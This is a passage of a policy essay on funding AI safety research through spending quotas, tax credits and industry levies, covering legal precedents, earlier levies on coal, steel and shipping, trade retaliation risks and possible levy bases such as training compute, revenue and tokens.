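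The industry also disputed what counted as research. In 2010, when members' official ratio was 8.2 percent, the association said the figures understated their spending by 20 percent. Research Money's report on the figures found that most of this extra spending wasn't research and development. Adding 20 percent would have raised the official ratio to 9.8 percent, so members could have nearly met the target just by changing the definition.

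### A third of the research budget

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than a dozen other prominent academics called on AI companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research funding on safety and ethical use, as Insurance Journal reported. *Science* published a version of their paper in 2024.

Having to spend a third of their research budgets on safety would be a huge change for AI developers. *Racing to Safety* (2026), a law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, estimates that developers invest tens to hundreds of times as much in making AI powerful as in making it safe. Under this requirement, they would spend only twice as much on other research as on safety. A developer with a research budget of $9 billion would have to spend $3 billion on safety, roughly what everyone together now spends on AI safety.

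OpenAI had made a similar promise a few months earlier, in July 2023. It said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to a new "superalignment" team over the next four years. The team would study how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

The pledge was smaller than it may have sounded. If a company has secured 100 units of computing and pledges 20 of them, those 20 will be only 2 percent of the total once it has 1,000. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing budget. Many people probably understood it that way, but a fixed share of the budget would have been a much larger promise for a company that was growing quickly.

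Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team and its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His complaint suggests that a public promise gave the team little protection when other parts of the company wanted the same chips. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its pledge, since the company had four years to keep it and could have planned to provide most of the computing later. The Canadian drug makers at least had to report their spending to a public agency every year.

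### How to meet a quota without doing anything new

Suppose the law requires a developer to spend a third of its $900 million research budget, or $300 million, on safety. The developer currently spends $40 million on teams that study dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour. It also spends $260 million on training its chatbot to follow instructions and answer politely, which it needs to do to sell the chatbot. If it moves this training into a new "alignment" department, its safety spending rises to $300 million and it meets the quota without running any extra experiments.

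The quota would be so easy to evade because the developer wouldn't exactly be lying. Getting a model to follow instructions is part of getting it to behave as intended, and the same methods can teach it to refuse to help with a weapon.

The usual definitions of research don't solve the problem. Canada counts spending that would have qualified for a research tax credit under its 1987 rules, which include laboratory work and clinical trials up to the third phase but exclude market research, sales promotion, quality control and routine data collection. The OECD's Frascati Manual, which government statisticians use, defines research as work that is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Brazil's regulator requires companies to show that a software project faced a technological barrier that existing knowledge couldn't overcome, with a risk of failure.

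These tests all separate research from routine work. A safety quota also has to separate research that a developer needs for its products from research that it would otherwise neglect. A new method for making chatbots more obedient could pass every test, even if the developer needed it for its products.

Brazil does something similar for geology. An oil company can count some surveys of underground rock towards its research duty, but not surveys it has already promised to carry out under an exploration contract, or surveys confined to areas where it or another company already holds a contract. These rules exclude much of the work that companies would do anyway.

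A better rule for AI would count only the additional cost of safety work that goes into a product. Excluding everything that goes into a product would exclude some of the most useful safety work. If the developer spent $15 million of the $260 million on stopping its chatbot from helping with weapons, it could count only that $15 million. Its total would be $55 million, and it would have to spend another $245 million on real safety research. Deciding which costs are additional would be hard, but probably easier than deciding whether a whole department works on safety.

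Auditors who only checked invoices, as Brazil's inspectors mostly did, wouldn't catch the relabelling, because the developer did spend $260 million on training. To catch it, auditors would need to understand the research and ask what it found. They should also compare each year's spending with the previous year's, using the same definitions. A developer whose safety budget jumped from $40 million to $300 million without new staff, computing or projects would need to explain the increase.

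A rule that only published research counts would help too. Developers don't want to give rivals the methods that make their chatbots pleasant to use, so they would be less keen to claim this work as safety research if they had to publish it. Others could also use the published work, which a mandate doesn't otherwise guarantee. But developers would have to publish the research itself, not just the amount they spent. Canada has published the drug makers' spending for more than thirty years, and the main result has been what Henderson (2017) described in *Pharmaceutical R&D spending remains far below industry’s 10% commitment* as an annual sparring match between the industry and the PMPRB.

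Brazil's requirement to spend part of the money at outside institutions is probably the best protection against relabelling, since a developer can't easily pass off its own product training as a university's work. It doesn't prevent capture, though, because the company still chooses which university gets the money and for what.

### Paying developers to do it

A government could offer companies a tax credit for safety research instead of requiring them to fund it. The credit would reduce the tax they owe, so taxpayers would bear part of the cost. ARI proposes a credit of 25 percent for ten years. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on safety than it did the year before, publish its findings except for sensitive details, and maintain a public policy on how it manages the risks of its models.

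The memo doesn't make clear whether the credit would apply to all of a developer's safety spending or only to the increase. Suppose a developer spent $100 million last year and spends $101 million this year. If the credit covered everything, the government would pay the developer more than $25 million for $1 million of extra research. If it covered only the increase, the developer would get $250,000.

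The second version is much cheaper, but it gives developers a reason to alternate between high and low spending. A developer that spends an extra dollar this year gains 25 cents, but also raises next year's baseline. If its spending is growing anyway, it will get 25 cents less next year, so it gains almost nothing except receiving the money sooner. It would do better to alternate between $100 million and $200 million, because it would then collect $25 million every other year without raising its average spending. Using the average of several previous years as the baseline would reduce this problem but not remove it.

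A 25 percent credit also changes few decisions. It cuts the developer's cost for a $10 million project to $7.5 million, so it matters only if the project is worth between those amounts to the developer. If the project is worth less, the developer still won't do it, and if it is worth more, the developer would have done it anyway and can spend the credit on making its models more powerful. In the earlier example, a project that cost 10 would prevent harm to the public, but each firm gained only 1, so a credit would have to cover more than 90 percent of the cost before any firm did it alone. At that point the government might as well pay for the research itself and choose the researchers.

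Developers could relabel work to claim a credit too. ARI's eight qualifying areas include data privacy and how people and AI can work together, and a company could describe a good deal of ordinary product development in those terms. But it would gain less than under a quota. Each relabelled dollar would earn the company 25 cents from taxpayers, whereas under a quota it would save a whole dollar that the company would otherwise have to spend on safety.

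The main advantage of a tax credit is political. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel wrote their article for a US government that sees AI as a race with China and wants to remove regulations. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, which should provoke less opposition from developers than a levy or a quota. An ordinary credit would have little immediate value to developers that owe no income tax because they make no profit, unless the government paid them the unused amount in cash. The government could also let them use the credit later.

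Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would add incentives for customers to buy secure AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety research. In an earlier draft, they proposed tax penalties that would escalate if a developer didn't comply, according to the abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*.

Taking back tax benefits would work somewhat like a research levy that only unsafe developers paid. This meets the Productivity Commission's condition that a company's payment should depend on the harm it causes. But somebody would have to decide which developers were unsafe, and those developers would have a strong incentive to contest the decision. The revenue would also be unpredictable. If every developer met the standard, public research would get nothing from this source, even if nobody yet knew whether the standard was strict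 enough.

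## Can a levy survive in court and across borders?

An American levy on AI developers would probably survive in court if Congress passed it and said clearly what the money was for. Other countries have more reason to worry about trade, because most of the companies they would charge are American and the United States has threatened tariffs on countries that tax its technology firms. Coal and steel producers in several European countries paid a joint levy for more than forty years, but shipping companies asked for a worldwide levy and never got one.

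### Who may set the rate

Only Congress can create a federal levy, but it often lets an agency set the rate. Opponents of a charge on telephone companies recently asked the Supreme Court to end this practice.

Since 1996 Congress has required every company that carries calls between states to pay into the Universal Service Fund. The fund subsidises phone and internet services for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate by dividing the expected cost of the subsidies by the companies' expected revenue. At a rate of 25 percent, a company that expects to earn $100 million owes $25 million, which it can add to its customers' bills. A private non-profit company, owned by an association of telephone carriers, prepares the estimates and handles the money.

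The rate reached 25.2 percent in early 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, asked the FCC to set it at zero, then went to court. It argued that Congress had handed its power to tax to the FCC, which had passed it on to a private company. A federal appeals court ruled that the two transfers together were unconstitutional, without deciding whether either was unconstitutional on its own. The US Supreme Court disagreed, by six votes to three, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

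The majority used a test from 1928, which asks whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The challengers wanted a stricter rule for taxes, requiring Congress to set a rate or a maximum amount. Justice Elena Kagan replied that such a rule would allow a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, but would strike down one that set tight limits in words. It would also threaten the charges that pay for the Federal Reserve and bank deposit insurance, since Congress put no number in those laws either. The majority didn't think it mattered whether the charge was a tax or a fee.

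The law requires the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for its programmes. Kagan read this as a maximum as well as a minimum, so the FCC may not collect more than the programmes need. But this limits the FCC only if the programmes have limits too. The majority found that they did, because the law names the groups who can benefit and restricts the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already common in American homes. The three dissenters thought the FCC could get around most of these conditions.

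Congress could write an AI levy the same way. Suppose it defined a research programme that cost $500 million a year and told an agency to collect that much from companies with a combined $100 billion in AI revenue. The rate would be 0.5 percent, and if revenue doubled, it would fall to 0.25 percent. This would solve one of the problems with earmarking, because the research budget would not depend on how much the industry sold.

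The hard part would be defining the programme, because "AI safety research" is much vaguer than a phone line for a rural clinic. A law that listed eligible grant recipients and research topics, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, would be safer in court than one that directed an agency to collect whatever it needed to make AI safe. A maximum rate would also be worth including. The Constitution doesn't require one, but three justices think it requires something similar, and developers would probably object less to a levy with a known limit.

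Developers could also go to court if the fund collected far more than it needed, much as nuclear operators did before a court ended their waste fee in 2013.

The ruling leaves some room for companies to help run a levy. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld one that let them propose prices, which an agency could reject. In the FCC case, the Court likened the private administrator's role to that of the coal producers in the 1940 case, and said it didn't matter how rarely the FCC changed the administrator's figures. So a board of AI developers could recommend a rate or a list of projects, as long as an agency made the final decision. Romer's industry boards, which would have spent compulsory payments without sending them through the government, might be harder to defend.

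### Mushrooms and beef

American payers have had more success arguing that a levy makes them pay for speech they disagree with. Two cases about nearly identical farm advertising levies had opposite outcomes.

A 1990 law let a council of mushroom producers and importers charge up to one cent a pound for promotion, research and information. The council spent almost all of the money advertising mushrooms in general. United Foods, a large grower in Tennessee, wanted shoppers to think its mushrooms were better than its competitors'. In 1996 it stopped paying its bill, which Rimensnyder's *Got Shrooms?* puts at $8,000 a month.

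The Supreme Court ruled for United Foods by six votes to three in 2001, in an opinion that FindLaw reproduces. Four years earlier, the Court had allowed a similar charge on growers of California tree fruit. Those growers already had to sell their crops under joint rules that replaced much of the competition between them, and the advertising was a small part of that system. Mushroom growers competed freely, and the government made them act together only to pay for the advertisements. The majority thought this violated the First Amendment because a compulsory payment for speech needs some purpose beyond the speech itself.

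Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He saw the levy as ordinary economic regulation to prevent free riding, and cited a witness who had told Congress that the industry's voluntary campaigns were unreliable and unfair. He also found it strange that the levy would have been legal if the government had restricted the growers more. His objection is reasonable, because a grower who dislikes paying for advertising would probably dislike price controls more.

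The government also argued that the advertisements were its own speech, but it raised this too late for the Court to consider. Appeals courts later rejected the same argument for beef, pork and dairy products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Product "Check-off" Programs*. The beef case then reached the Supreme Court.

Cattle producers and importers paid $1 for each animal sold or imported. In the 2000 financial year the national beef board collected more than $48 million and spent over $29 million of it on promotion in the United States. Some ranchers wanted to persuade people that American or grain-fed beef was better, and complained that the advertisements treated all beef as the same.

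The ranchers lost *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) in the US Supreme Court by six votes to three. The majority held that the message was government speech because Congress had set its basic content and the agriculture secretary could veto any word of it. Taxpayers can't refuse to fund government speech because they disagree with it, and the majority applied the same rule to a tax on one industry. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the First Amendment gives nobody "a right to pay one's taxes into the general fund".

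The dissenters thought the government should at least have to identify itself, since many of the advertisements named "America's Beef Producers" as their funder. The majority left open whether a rancher could win by showing that people attributed the advertisements' message to him.

### What this means for a research levy

Both farm laws also allowed spending on research, but neither lawsuit concerned that spending. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen isn't obviously speech, although the report on the test is. A developer might object to paying for a paper that concluded its model was too dangerous to sell.

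The beef ruling would be an awkward defence for a research levy, because it is strongest when an official approves every word, and the research would be much more credible if no official had that power. Few good scientists would take money that required official approval of what they wrote.

The government would have other arguments. If the levy were part of a system of testing and licensing, it would look more like the tree fruit charge than the mushroom one. The Court also ruled in 2000 that a public university could make students pay for campus groups they disliked, provided it didn't favour particular viewpoints in distributing the money. Grants chosen by outside scientists on merit should come closer to this standard than grants reserved for people who already think AI is dangerous.

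California's cigarette tax is an even more useful precedent. It funded research and state advertisements that portrayed tobacco companies as dishonest. R.J. Reynolds and another tobacco company sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2004. If a state can tax companies to pay for advertisements that attack them, it should be able to tax them for research that might embarrass them.

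This isn't certain, because the state ran those advertisements itself, whereas independent researchers would write the AI papers. In 2018 the Supreme Court also overruled a union-fee case that it had relied on in the mushroom case, and gave more protection to people who object to paying for private speech. An AI fund could reduce the legal risk by sending the money through a public agency, keeping developers' names off the results and refusing to pay for advertising or lobbying.

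### Europe's fee on large platforms

All 27 European Union governments normally have to agree to an EU tax, which is the first obstacle to a levy there. The EU can charge companies for the cost of regulating them without unanimous agreement, as it does under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The biggest platforms and search engines pay an annual fee that depends on how many people in the EU use them each month.

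Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023. In September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled on procedural grounds the European Commission's fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had counted users with a common method, based on data from other companies, and had attached the method to its decisions on individual platforms. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the judgments, the method was so essential to the fee that the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the national governments can block before it takes effect.

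The companies still had to pay. The General Court found nothing wrong with the obligation itself, so it kept the annulled decisions in force to give the Commission time to replace them. The Commission must do so within 12 months of the judgments becoming final. The deadline for an appeal was about 20 November 2025, so if nobody appealed, the Commission has until about 20 November 2026.

TikTok welcomed the ruling and said it would follow the development of the delegated act (Brussels Signal, *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*, 2025). Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, a tiny amount for a company of its size. But the dispute may not be over, because the judges didn't decide whether it was fair to count users with other companies' data (Tar and Newman, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, 2025). Meta and TikTok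 could raise this again when the Commission issues new decisions.

An AI levy would depend on similar measurements, whether it counted users or computing. A legislature could avoid this kind of lawsuit by deciding who sets the measuring method, and by what procedure, before any invoices go out.

The cap on the European fee would also suit AI badly. The fee can't exceed 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide annual net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this left profitable companies to cover the unprofitable ones' share. The same cap would exempt unprofitable AI developers, including some that build the most capable models.

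The fee also pays only for supervision. The EU would probably need a different legal basis to charge developers for wider safety research, or would have to leave such a charge to national governments.

### The coal and steel levy

Europe has charged an industry across national borders to fund research before. The European Coal and Steel Community, which later grew into the EU, began in 1952 with France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Its executive, the High Authority, could tax coal and steel companies directly and started doing so in January 1953.

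The founding treaty limited the levy to 1 percent of the average value of production unless governments agreed to more by a two-thirds majority. The rate rose to 0.9 percent in 1953 and was about 0.3 percent for much of the 1980s. The High Authority converted the percentage into a fixed charge on each tonne of a product, so a company paid the same amount per tonne whatever price it got for its steel.

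Some of the money went to research on producing and using coal and steel and on protecting workers, including studies of the lung diseases miners get from dust. The treaty required the results of this research to be available to everyone concerned in the Community. The rest of the levy paid for things like administration, retraining workers who lost their jobs and backing loans to the industry.

The High Authority had strong powers to collect the levy. It could demand information from companies, check it, and fine them up to 1 percent of their annual turnover for lying or refusing. A company that paid late owed up to 5 percent extra for each quarter of delay. If it still didn't pay, the High Authority could enforce its decision through the national courts. Those courts could check that the document was genuine, but only the Community's own court could reconsider whether the company owed the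 money.

Producers also had no practical way to avoid the levy by moving. A mining company can't move its coal, and abandoning a steelworks to save less than 1 percent would have made no sense. A French steelmaker gained nothing by moving to Belgium, because the rate was the same there. The levy didn't apply to imports from outside the Community, which gave foreign producers a small advantage, but tariffs and transport costs would usually have mattered more.

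The Community reduced the levy to zero in 1998 and had about €1.6 billion in assets when its treaty expired in 2002. The member governments could have divided these assets among themselves, but they gave them to the EU to fund research related to coal and steel. At first the fund spent only the income from its investments. After interest rates fell, governments agreed in 2021 to sell some of the assets so that the fund could spend €111 million a year until 2027. This is about 7 percent of the original sum, so the fund will probably shrink. Even so, it has paid for research for more than twenty years after companies last paid the levy.

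An AI levy could build a similar endowment while developers' revenue was high. This would protect research from a later fall in revenue, but would be a poor choice if the most important research had to happen in the next few years.

### Two dollars a tonne

Shipping companies are much harder to tax than steelworks. An owner can register a ship in Panama or Liberia and buy its fuel in Singapore, so a country that taxed its own fleet would mainly drive owners to register elsewhere.

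In December 2019 the International Chamber of Shipping and other industry groups asked governments to make every large ship pay $2 for each tonne of fuel, to fund research on ships that don't emit greenhouse gases. The world fleet burns around 250 million tonnes a year, so the charge would have raised about $500 million a year, or $5 billion over ten years. If fuel cost $500 a tonne, the charge would have added 0.4 percent to a ship's fuel bill.

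The companies wanted the charge to be compulsory to prevent free riding. They may also have hoped to avoid a larger one, as American electric utilities did when they founded EPRI. Enforcement would have been fairly easy. Large ships already had to report their fuel use, and a ship can't avoid ports, where inspectors can check its papers whatever flag it flies.

The proposal needed the agreement of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping. Several governments supported it, including Greece, Japan, Liberia and Singapore. Environmental groups thought it was far too small and would delay a real price on carbon. The charge of $2 per tonne of fuel was equivalent to about 65 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide, since burning a tonne of fuel produces about 3.1 tonnes of the gas. The Marshall Islands and the Solomon Islands, which are threatened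 by rising seas, wanted $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Some developing countries worried instead that a small charge would set a precedent for a bigger one and make their trade more expensive. Governments also disagreed about who would control the money.

The IMO's environment committee discussed the idea again in June 2022 but didn't adopt it. Those who wanted a $100 levy were understandably unenthusiastic, but they didn't get one either. At the proposed rate, the research fund would have raised more than $1 billion by the end of 2025 if collection had started in 2023.

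The committee approved a larger scheme in April 2025, by 63 votes to 16. Ships that missed targets for cleaner fuel would pay $100 or $380 for each tonne of excess emissions, depending on how far they fell short. The scheme was expected to raise more than $10 billion a year, some of it for research. But the United States had walked out of the talks, and before the final vote it threatened countries that supported the scheme with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. In October 2025 governments voted by 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

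The coal and steel levy avoided this problem because six governments had agreed to the High Authority's powers in advance, so no single government could later stop it from collecting the money. A worldwide AI levy would be more like the shipping charge, because governments would have to negotiate it when the companies and countries that disliked it were already rich enough to resist.

### Could a developer leave?

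A country can introduce an AI levy without a worldwide agreement. Whether it could sustain the levy alone depends partly on how easily developers could avoid it. They could avoid a national charge on training by building their next data centre abroad, or by renting computing there in the meantime.

Developers would find it much harder to avoid a charge on what they sell in the country. If a developer earns $2 billion a year from British customers and Britain charges 0.5 percent of that, the developer owes $10 million a year wherever it trained the model. To avoid paying, it would have to give up the $2 billion.

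Companies sometimes withdraw a service to avoid paying. In 2023 Canada passed a law to make Meta and Google pay news publishers, and Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. News was a small part of what Meta offered, so it could drop news and keep its Canadian users. A company that sells access to an AI model would lose its customers in a country if it withdrew the model there. It could delay new models or offer a weaker version, but it probably wouldn't do this to save half a percent of its revenue.

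### Could a country withstand retaliation?

Trade retaliation is probably a more serious danger than relocation. The best evidence comes from digital services taxes, which several countries charge on the revenue that large technology companies earn from local users. The EU tried to agree on a common tax, but Ireland and some Nordic countries opposed it, so France introduced its own 3 percent tax in 2019.

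The American government investigated the tax and concluded that it discriminated against American companies, partly because France had set the revenue thresholds so high that few other companies would pay. In 2020 it announced a 25 percent tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags. The tariff would have collected up to $325 million a year, close to what the tax was raising. The United States suspended the tariff before it took effect, and France kept its tax.

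Canada gave up its 3 percent digital services tax after President Trump broke off trade talks over it on 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due. The Canadian government announced on 29 June that it would repeal the tax. Canada's parliamentary budget office had expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. But Canada sells more than C$500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so a 1 percent tariff on all of them would have cost more than C$5 billion a year. India also dropped a 6 percent charge on online advertising in 2025 while negotiating with the United States.

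Britain has charged 2 percent since 2020, and it kept the tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. So the threats don't always work, even against a country that wants a deal. It may have helped that Britain's rate was lower than Canada's and that American companies had been paying it for five years.

An AI levy outside the United States would face much the same complaint as the French tax. If it applied only to developers of the most capable models, nearly all the money would come from American companies. A government could make the levy easier to defend by charging its own developers at the same rate, as France would have to do with Mistral, and by using a lower threshold, although this would put more of the burden on small companies. Unlike a tax that goes into the French budget, a levy that paid for research with published results would also benefit American developers,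 but a president who objects to foreign taxes on principle might still oppose it.

A small levy isn't necessarily safe from retaliation either. A 0.5 percent British levy on $10 billion of AI revenue would raise $50 million. A 1 percent American tariff on the roughly £60 billion of goods Britain sells to the United States each year would come to £600 million, more than ten times as much. In August 2025 Trump also threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. Such restrictions would be especially damaging to a country that wanted to do AI safety research, because its researchers would need those chips.

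The United States could avoid most of this by imposing the levy itself, since most of the companies paying it would be American and no foreign government would retaliate for them. Other countries might do better starting with a fee for testing models before release, charged to every developer that wants to sell there and set close to what the testing costs. That would raise less for research, but it would be harder to describe as a tax on successful American companies.

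## What could an AI levy be charged on?

The main things an AI levy could be charged on are the computing used to train models, all the computing or chips a company buys, its research spending, its revenue, and the tokens it sells. Revenue is probably the best base for raising money, because accountants already measure it and companies can't easily hide it. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, and the bases that track danger more closely are easier to avoid or harder to measure.

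### Raising $500 million a year

Suppose a government wants $500 million a year for research. The rate depends on how much money the base covers:

| Levy base | Yearly size | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capital spending of four technology firms | $725 billion | 0.07% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $135 billion | 0.37% |
| AI research spending | $50 billion (invented) | 1% |
| Cost of the largest training runs | $7 billion (assumed) | 7% |

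The revenue figure combines two news reports that relied on unnamed sources. Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September 2026, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Both are unaudited and extrapolate from recent sales to a full year. At 0.37 percent, the levy would add about 7 cents to a $20 subscription if the customer paid all of it. Google and other developers would also pay the levy, so a lower rate could raise the same amount.

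Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their planned spending. Only part of this spending goes to AI chips. If half did, a charge on chips alone would have to be about 0.14 percent.

The research figure is only illustrative, and the training figure is a rough guess, because outsiders don't know how much computing the newest models used. I assume developers together train ten very large models a year, using 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for each, on chips that perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. Training each model would then take about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million. The levy would be $50 million per model, or $10 million for every 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

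If developers trained only three such models a year, the rate would have to be about 24 percent. The levy's income would also be erratic, since one cancelled run would cost the fund $50 million.

### Training compute

Regulators like training compute because it is fairly easy to measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that compute can be counted and detected, and that only a few companies make the chips. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for taxing tokens, points out that cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether it is for training. A developer that owns its data centres would have to open its own records to inspectors.

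A charge on training also discourages the activity that worries many safety researchers most. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax should fall on customers' use when the harm grows with use, as the harm from electricity demand does. They argue that it should fall on production when the harm comes from production and is hard to reverse, and give the example of powerful models being available without restrictions or safeguards.

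A charge on every training run would fall on students and hospitals, so the law would need a threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If reaching the threshold triggered a $50 million charge, developers would stop just short of it. Charging only for the operations above the threshold would avoid this.

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in four years. It would then fall below a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> despite being just as dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a critic, Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A government could lower the threshold regularly,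 but it would then apply to more and more small developers.

Developers can also get around a threshold deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or use more computing when the model is run. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the original model. The law could count all the computing that ever went into a model, including what earlier owners used, but then a start-up that adapted a free model might owe millions of dollars for someone else's training run.

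The biggest problem for a levy on training is that developers can use more computing to run their models. A model often gives better answers without further training if it works on a question for longer or tries it many times. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a ratio of about 1 to 4 between computing for training and for use, and predicts that the share for use will grow. At that ratio, a charge on training would miss four-fifths of the computing. *Beyond Training* compares the existing threshold rules and finds that they all apply only to training compute.

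*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests fixing this by having the rules cover every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus smaller ones, perhaps from 10<sup>24</sup>, trained to benefit from a lot of computing during use. This would work better for deciding who has to pay than for deciding how much. Someone has to judge whether a model belongs in the second group, and companies would dispute that judgement more if millions of dollars depended on it.

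### Chips and other computing

A charge on all computing would cover both training and use. The easiest version would fall on chips when companies buy or import them, because a few manufacturers make most of the advanced ones and keep sales records. Ramzanali's list of possible taxes includes one on chips, paid by data centre operators, importers and exporters.

But data centres also store photographs and run payrolls. Faivre and Cen point out how hard it is to separate AI from other work, and ask whether the electricity used by a search engine counts if the searches later help to train a model. A levy on advanced AI chips would avoid some of this difficulty, but scientists also use those chips to design drugs and forecast the weather.

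The levy would also reach the wrong companies first. Amazon and Microsoft would pay the levy on chips that they rent to others, and would presumably try to recover the money by raising rents. Academic safety researchers would then pay slightly more for computing, though at 0.07 percent, a researcher with a $100,000 computing budget would lose at most $70.

A company could avoid a levy on chips by putting them in another country or by keeping old ones for longer. The levy would also be only loosely related to risk, because two companies that bought the same chips would pay the same amount even if one used them to test models for dangerous abilities and the other used them to remove safeguards.

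### Research spending

A charge on research spending would be closer to the source of new abilities than a charge on sales. Companies already record research costs in their accounts, and tax offices check some of these costs. But AI developers would have a reason to call some of their research something else, since that would reduce their levy. Canadian drug makers had the opposite incentive, to count more of their spending as research, because they had promised to reach a research spending target.

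The levy would also tax safety research unless the law let developers deduct it. A developer that spent $9 billion on research, including $1 billion on safety, would owe $90 million at 1 percent, or $80 million with the deduction. The deduction would give developers a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research, but a much weaker one than under a spending mandate, because each relabelled dollar would save only 1 cent. At such a low rate, it might be better to tax safety research too and avoid arguments over what counts as safety.

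Whether a levy should fall on research or on customers depends partly on whether you want to slow research down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a similar choice for a developer that needs more computing for safety work and can take it either from customers or from research on more capable models. Taking it from that research is more attractive if the research already uses a large share of the computing, or if its pace depends little on computing, because the research is then delayed less. It is also more attractive if much safety progress happens without dedicated computing, because slower research gives that progress more time.

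A levy transfers money rather than computing power, but the same reasoning applies. A charge on research or training makes more sense if safety researchers mainly need time, and a charge on revenue if they mainly need money. A 1 percent charge would slow AI development very little, so anyone who wanted a slowdown would need a much higher rate or a different policy.

### Revenue

A levy on revenue would reach unprofitable developers, which have sales but, as Ramzanali notes, pay no federal corporate income tax. Auditors, investors and tax offices all have reasons to check the sales figures.

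Some companies bundle AI with other products. If Google added a chatbot to a $30 office subscription, it could claim that customers paid $29 for the email and $1 for the chatbot. The tax office could compare the $1 with the price of similar chatbots sold separately, but only if some exist. A developer might also sell cheaply to an affiliate that resells at full price, so the law would have to cover deals between related companies.

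The larger gap is that a revenue levy misses companies that give their models away. A company that releases a model for anyone to download earns nothing directly from it and would owe nothing, even though the company can't recall the model and users can train away its safeguards. A company that sells access through a monitored service has more control over its model but would pay on every sale. At 0.37 percent, the levy wouldn't cause many free releases.

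A revenue levy also misses developers' internal use of their own models. A company could use a dangerous model for months to write code for the next one and owe nothing until it sold something. A token levy would have the same gap. A minimum charge for any developer above a training threshold, with or without sales, would partly close it. The threshold would still be hard to define, but less money would depend on the definition.

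### Why tax tokens instead of computing?

Irwin and colleagues want to replace the tax revenue that governments would lose if AI took people's jobs, not to fund safety research. But much of their argument is about measurement, so it also applies to a research levy.

They define a token tax as a percentage added to what the provider bills for tokens. At 10 percent, a company that billed $1 would pay the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final use, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Companies with revenue below a set amount would also be exempt. They rate both token taxes and taxes on computing as highly auditable, but think token taxes are less likely to hold back innovation.

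Their main argument against taxing computing is that the amount of computing a task needs keeps changing. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then finds a way to generate the same tokens with half as many operations. The website is worth as much as before, and a tax on tokens would raise as much as before, but a tax on operations would raise only half as much.

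This is a good argument for tokens as a measure of use, and it partly applies to danger. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers doesn't become safer because it runs more cheaply. But tokens don't measure danger either, since a developer would pay the same levy on a million tokens of recipes as on a million tokens of working attack code.

A percentage of the token bill is also almost the same as a tax on revenue. A true token tax would be a fixed amount per token, which is a bad idea when prices are falling because the tax becomes a larger share of the price. If a million tokens cost $5, a levy of 2 cents would be 0.4 percent of the price. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that summarises objections to the tax, says token prices have recently fallen roughly 200-fold a year. Even if they fell only tenfold a year, the same 2 cents would be 4 percent of the price after one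 year and 40 percent after two.

Politicians should also compare a fixed charge with the price of what it taxes before they propose it. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes a plan by Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, to charge "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data". If the unit were a token, a charge of a hundredth of a cent would come to $100 per million tokens, which is twenty times a price of $5 per million. Steyer's campaign said the tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers, which is nearly the opposite of what Irwin and colleagues propose.

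### Can anyone count the tokens?

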